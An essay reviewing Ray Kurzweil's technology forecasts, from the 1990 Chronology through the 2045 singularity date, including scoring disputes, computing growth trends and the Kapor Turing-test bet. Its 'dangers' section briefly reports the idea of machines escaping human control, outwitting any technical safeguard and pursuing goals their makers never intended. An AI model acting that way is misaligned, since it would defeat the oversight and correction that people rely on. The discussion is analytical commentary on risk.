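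It is less clear how much foresight this took, a point John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, raises in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel service since 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up numbers, buy train tickets and flirt with strangers. In the United States about 40 online services had 750,000 customers. Kurzweil deserves credit for seeing that online services would spread to everyone and go wireless, but he was extrapolating from services that already existed.

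The Soviet claim is much weaker, because Kurzweil never says that the state will collapse and gives no date. On pages 445 to 447 he makes a good argument that the Soviet Union must either give its engineers modern computers, "opening the floodgates to free communication", or decline into a third-rate power. But he says it is "not yet clear" whether such societies can shift their bureaucracies, and he warns that computers could equally well serve "efficient and effective totalitarian control".

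He also seems to have written this passage quite late. He mentions Gorbachev's reforms and writes that reactionary forces in China "have taken a major step backward", presumably referring to the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989. By then the communist states were visibly in trouble. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, two years before the Web opened to the public. Fax machines and early e-mail may have helped a little, but the worldwide network he described in his 2010 summary did not yet exist.

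China is a counterexample to the more hopeful half of the argument. Kurzweil thought oppressive societies would struggle to pay for computers and their development, but the Chinese government has done so while tightly controlling what its citizens read.

### Why the scores differ so much

Kurzweil's best-known score, 86 percent, covers 147 forecasts for 2009 from his 1999 book. He grades and discusses each of them in his self-review. The review also includes five pages of quotations from the 1990 book (pp. 124–28), but no grades for its forecasts. The quotations leave out the Chronology, so the cybernetic chauffeur and the walking exoskeletons don't appear.

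Other people have arrived at very different numbers:

| Grader | Forecasts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 from the 1999 book | 94 percent correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 from the same book | 86 percent correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 from the same book | About 42 percent true or weakly true |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from a Wikipedia list covering several books | 7 percent correct |

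Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009. They found fewer than half true.

The number of forecasts depends on how the scorer divides them. Kurzweil split the same set of forecasts for one year into 108 and later into 147, while Armstrong split it into 172. Splitting a sentence helps the forecaster when only half of it is right, because the right half is then scored separately.

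Luu scored a list that Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86 percent figure. It combines the 1990 Chronology with forecasts for 2009 and 2019 from the 1999 book. The 2019 forecasts are much bolder, and Kurzweil could not have graded them in 2010. Luu notes that the list also leaves out the chess forecast, but adding it would only raise the score from 4 out of 59 (7 percent) to 5 out of 60 (8 percent). Luu also gives a more generous count of 7 out of 62 (11 percent).

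Kurzweil is lenient about dates, calling a forecast "essentially correct" if it looks likely to come true within a couple of years. But by his own count only 12 of the 147 forecasts needed this allowance, and he would still score 78 percent without it.

Kurzweil defends the allowance with a scene from his own film, in which a program fails the Turing test in 2029, the year his bet with Kapor ends, and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil thinks his vision would still have been essentially correct, because his critics expect a machine to take centuries to pass, if one ever does. This is a fair reply to someone who says "never" but a poor one for anyone using the dates to plan. Kurzweil himself says he began making forecasts because most inventions fail through bad timing.

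A forecast that misses its date by a few years can also be far off in the quantity it predicts. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. In 2010 he pointed out that IBM would have one running in 2012, and that it would be nearly eight times faster than the fastest existing computer. So a year after the forecast fell due, the fastest computer had about an eighth of the predicted speed.

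Kurzweil's and Luu's scores differ mostly because they interpret the forecasts' wording differently. Both graded a forecast that by 2009 there would be computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Kurzweil marks it essentially correct, citing the iPod nano and a wrist computer. Luu marks it wrong because he reads "and" as requiring all four sizes, and only the book-sized computers were in use. Kurzweil also marks as correct a forecast that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and part of his evidence is a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Luu seems too strict about lists of examples, but pockets for carrying gadgets don't show that computers were embedded in clothing.

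Rennie mainly objects to this kind of elasticity. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear", because they would be so small. Taken literally, the forecast was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do what computers used to do, it was already coming true when he spoke, and some of the audience probably had such a device with them.

Kurzweil had already answered a similar charge from the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven forecasts for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil objected to picking seven from more than a hundred, and to "myopic interpretations of both the words used and the current reality". He objected to selective scoring again in 2012, when Alex Knapp of Forbes called his forecasts for 2009 mostly inaccurate. In a reply in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he called Knapp's headline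 "blatantly inaccurate" and again cited all 147 forecasts.

Kurzweil is right that a few failures can't establish an overall rate. But Rennie noticed that he reads some forecasts loosely and others strictly, depending on which helps him. He counts phones as jewellery, yet he defends his forecast of displays that project images into the eye by saying he never claimed they would be common. Kurzweil does admit some failures. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he repeated the 86 percent figure but named his forecast of self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

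None of these percentages accounts for how hard each forecast was to get right. Luu found that the correct forecasts tended to be dull, such as the forecast that the world economy would not collapse, or that cochlear implants, already spreading in 1999, would be widely used by 2019. Forecasters can raise their scores as high as they like by adding more forecasts like these.

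## From the 1990 book to the singularity argument

In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he replaced that range with a single year, 2029, and he has kept to it since. By 1999 he thought computing power was growing at an increasing rate, and he expected software to catch up with hardware in about a decade.

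| Book | Growth in computing per dollar | Human-level machine | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) | Doubles every 18 to 24 months | 2020–2070 | Machines surpass people "decades or centuries" ahead |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Doubling time keeps shrinking | 2029 | People and machines largely merge by 2099 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Doubling time keeps shrinking | 2029 | Singularity in 2045 |
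| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Exponential growth continues | 2029 | Singularity in 2045 |

### What the 1990 book leaves out

The 1990 book already contains several parts of Kurzweil's later singularity argument. He writes in the Chronology that computing per dollar has doubled at a roughly steady rate for forty years. He also predicts, in a line that Luu quotes, that "the pace of change will continue to accelerate". In the Postscript (pp. 459–63) he says that a computer able to understand what it reads could read everything ever written, and so know more than any person.

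Kurzweil doesn't combine these into a runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a better one, though the British mathematician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Kurzweil writes in the Postscript that human intelligence will go on driving the progress of machines "at least for the next half century". This leaves room for machines to take over the work after about 2040, but he doesn't discuss what would happen then. He also warns that human-level intelligence "will not automatically follow" once machines have as many components as the brain.

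The Postscript doesn't mention a singularity or a law of accelerating returns either. In "The Power of Ideas", the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil says he developed the law during the 1990s and found it hard to look beyond human-level machines when he wrote his first book. He also recalls that the first book put such machines "within the first half of the twenty-first century", although his fifty-year range extends twenty years past 2050.

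This makes Kurzweil's 2010 statement about the law hard to accept as it stands. In his self-review, he calls the law the "basis and fundamental thesis" of all three books, including the one he finished before he had developed it. His statement is easier to defend if the law means only that computing gets cheaper at a predictable exponential rate, which is how he summarises it at the start of the review. The 1990 forecasts rest on that idea, but not on the stronger claim that growth keeps speeding up because each stage helps build the next.

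### The law of accelerating returns

The stronger claim extends the 1990 argument from evolution. In a Scientific American article, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with each stage faster than the last. He says the 19th century brought as much technological progress as the ten centuries before it, and the first two decades of the 20th century matched all of the 19th. The article's subtitle also includes a step missing from the 1990 argument, that our creations will eclipse us and "their creations will eventually eclipse them".

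The Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of one of Kurzweil's talks, puts the doubling time for the rate of progress at about ten years. If the last decade counts as ten years of progress, the next brings 20 years' worth, the one after that 40, and the next century about 20,000 in total. By the same arithmetic, all of past history adds up to only 20 years' worth. Nobody has a unit for progress, so nobody can check whether the 19th century matched the ten centuries before it.

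In his 1999 book, Kurzweil says that computers doubled in speed every three years at the start of the 20th century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every twelve months by the late 1990s. He calls this doubly exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying the same as it does in ordinary exponential growth.

The difference is small at first and then enormous. Suppose one technology doubles every two years throughout. Another does the same for ten years, then doubles every year for ten years, then every six months:

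| After | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32 times | 32 times |
| 20 years | 1,024 times | about 33,000 times |
| 30 years | about 33,000 times | about 34 billion times |

Kurzweil has been inconsistent about what the law covers. Luu quotes him applying it to "all of technology" in 2005, but in the 2010 self-review he says it doesn't apply to technologies that aren't based on information, such as men's razors. Medicine falls somewhere in between. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would be more than a year. Luu notes that the actual annual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil has since moved that forecast to around 2030.

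### How he reached 2029

The date first appears in the 1999 book. For the hardware half of the reasoning, Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and that each connection does about 200 calculations a second. That comes to 20 million billion calculations a second. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could do about 2 billion a second. If that number doubled every year, it would match the brain's in 23 years, in 2020.

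With the 1990 book's doubling time of 22 months, a personal computer would match the raw speed of human vision in about 2045, but with the shorter time of twelve months, it would do so by 2020.

The predicted hardware did not arrive on time. In 2020, about $1,500 (roughly $1,000 in 1999 money) bought a graphics card that did some 36 trillion standard calculations a second, less than 1/500 of the predicted speed. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

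The extra nine years are mostly for software, for which Kurzweil has no comparable calculation. He seems to have chosen 2029 partly because the book's forecasting chapters cover 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, or ten, twenty, thirty and a hundred years after publication. In 2010, he defended forecasts that were a few years late by saying he had "specified by decades (not years)". His description of 2029 is also more guarded than the later slogan. In the book, computers routinely pass apparently valid versions of the Turing test by then, but people still argue about whether machines match human intelligence in all its variety.

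Kurzweil gave a fuller argument about software in 2005, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He argued that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year and that databases about the brain were doubling in size about as fast, and he expected working models of the brain to follow closely. Engineers could then copy the brain's methods, and he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

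This argument has held up poorly. In 2010 Kurzweil cited the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that expected to simulate the whole human neocortex by 2018. The project ended in 2024 without doing so. Developers created today's language models by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, without needing to scan a brain. This also reversed the order Kurzweil imagined in 1990, when he thought a machine would first learn to understand and then read everything. If a machine does pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, he will have been right about the date and the importance of hardware, but mostly wrong about where the software would come from.

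### 2045 and the singularity

*The Singularity Is Near* takes its central term from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised it in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge argued that machines more intelligent than people would drive progress themselves, and that we cannot foresee what would follow. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil keeps the idea of a sudden break but thinks we can say quite a lot about what would come after it. He also expects people to merge with the machines and share in their intelligence.

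AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's date for the singularity. He expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it will add 10^26 calculations a second each year, which he takes to be about the capacity of all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy that much. A year's spending would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he thinks is enough to transform human life completely.

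The last step requires computing per dollar to grow a billionfold in about 13 years, which means doubling about every five months. If it doubled every year, that growth would take thirty years, and the singularity would come in the early 2060s. If it doubled every 22 months, as in the 1990 book, the singularity would come in the late 2080s. The 2045 date therefore depends on growth that keeps accelerating. It also depends on intelligence coming with the hardware, an assumption Kurzweil had warned against in the Postscript.

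### Does the growth keep accelerating?

Luu thinks the evidence for acceleration was weak from the start. He says Kurzweil plotted a series of points from the era of silicon chips plus one much older point, from a time when the technology was improving at a different rate. Luu thinks Kurzweil then fitted something like a cubic curve, which bent upwards because of the old point, and "rounded up" the result to exponential acceleration. This criticism doesn't fit the chart Kurzweil relies on most, in the 1999 book, which covers a century and includes many machines from before silicon chips.

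Luu's other, stronger objection is that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and missed what the people making the chips already knew. Chips were improving unusually fast in the late 1990s because manufacturers were racing to beat an industry roadmap, and engineers widely expected this to end. They also expected to lose Dennard scaling, which had let smaller transistors run faster without the chip getting hotter. Luu says undergraduate classes covered this at the time.

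Kurzweil answers that a curve for computing as a whole can continue when the curve for one technology flattens. In 1999 he predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would end by about 2020. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology to carry the trend. They followed transistors, which engineers had a strong incentive to develop in the 1950s when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. He expects three-dimensional chips to come next. He also argues, in 1990 and again in 2010, that computing can keep growing because it uses hardly any materials or energy. That no longer describes the industry well, since data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency.

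Both men turned out to be partly right. Individual processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, as the engineers had expected, but computing continued to get cheaper because manufacturers put more processors to work in parallel. The rate did not accelerate, however. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. That is slower than the range Kurzweil gave in 1990 and much slower than the yearly doubling he assumed in 1999. AI improved faster than performance per dollar because companies spent far more on hardware and researchers found more efficient ways to use it.

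### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil backed his date of 2029 by betting Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by then. Kapor's spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, has its own entry in the 1990 Chronology. The bet was the first on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

The test has three judges, one computer and three human competitors, and each judge talks to every competitor for two hours by text. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four competitors by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people. This makes it harder to pass by luck, because a computer that barely convinces two judges could still rank last and fail.

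Kapor's main argument is that people get much of their knowledge from having bodies and emotions. As Futures Platform's *Human-like Computers By 2029?* explains, a judge in an unrestricted test may ask about anything in human life, and Kapor doubts that a machine could learn enough about it. His argument is a good reason to think that a machine wouldn't have human experiences, but a weaker reason to think that it would fail a text conversation, because people have written about their experiences at great length and language models learn from that writing. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win the bet.

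### The dangers

In the 1990 book, Kurzweil worries mostly about what people will do with machines. He has a section on automated warfare (pp. 434–38), and later warns that a government could use computer vision and networks to watch everyone, as in George Orwell's *1984*. He writes that whether computers lead to freedom or tyranny "will all depend on who controls the technology" (pp. 445–47), and he assumes that somebody will control it.

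In the Postscript, Kurzweil comes close to the question of machines escaping control. He calls the machines of 1990 "obedient servants that are not yet intelligent enough to question our demands", but doesn't ask what happens once they are. He also writes that society "would surely collapse" if a law banned computers. In 1990 he took this mainly as a sign of how useful they are, but it also means that people could no longer switch them all off if something went wrong.

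Kurzweil raised that worry in the 1999 book by quoting at length from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with homemade bombs. Kaczynski argued that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that they would have to accept whatever the machines decided. Kurzweil rejected his remedy of abandoning technology but took the argument seriously. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, also took it seriously. He read the passage in an advance copy and wrote a much gloomier essay for Wired, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000).

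Kurzweil's 2005 book has a long chapter on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and AI. He concedes that no purely technical safeguard can contain a machine more intelligent than its makers, because the machine will find a way around it. He hopes AI will share human values because it will develop within human society and eventually inside human bodies. In his 2024 book he distinguishes three dangers: people misusing AI, AI pursuing badly chosen goals, and AI ending up with goals its makers never intended. This account is much fuller than the one he gave in 1990, but he is still optimistic.

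### Where 2029 stands now

Kurzweil has not changed his dates. In a June 2024 interview with The Guardian, he repeated his date of 2029 for human-level AI, though he said machines might need a few more years to match the best people at some skills, such as writing prize-winning screenplays. In an October 2025 lecture at MIT, he again said that people would merge with AI by 2045 and become a million times more intelligent.

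Other people's forecasts have moved closer to Kurzweil's. According to his self-review, the most popular guesses at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research were that a machine would pass the Turing test in 25 years or in 50. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he jokes that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus had at times been so early that he was among the slow forecasters.

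AI researchers were more cautious when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date had been 2060. Doing every task is a much harder test than the one in Kapor's bet, which a machine could pass without being able to do most jobs. So Kurzweil could win the bet in 2029 even if the researchers are right about 2047.
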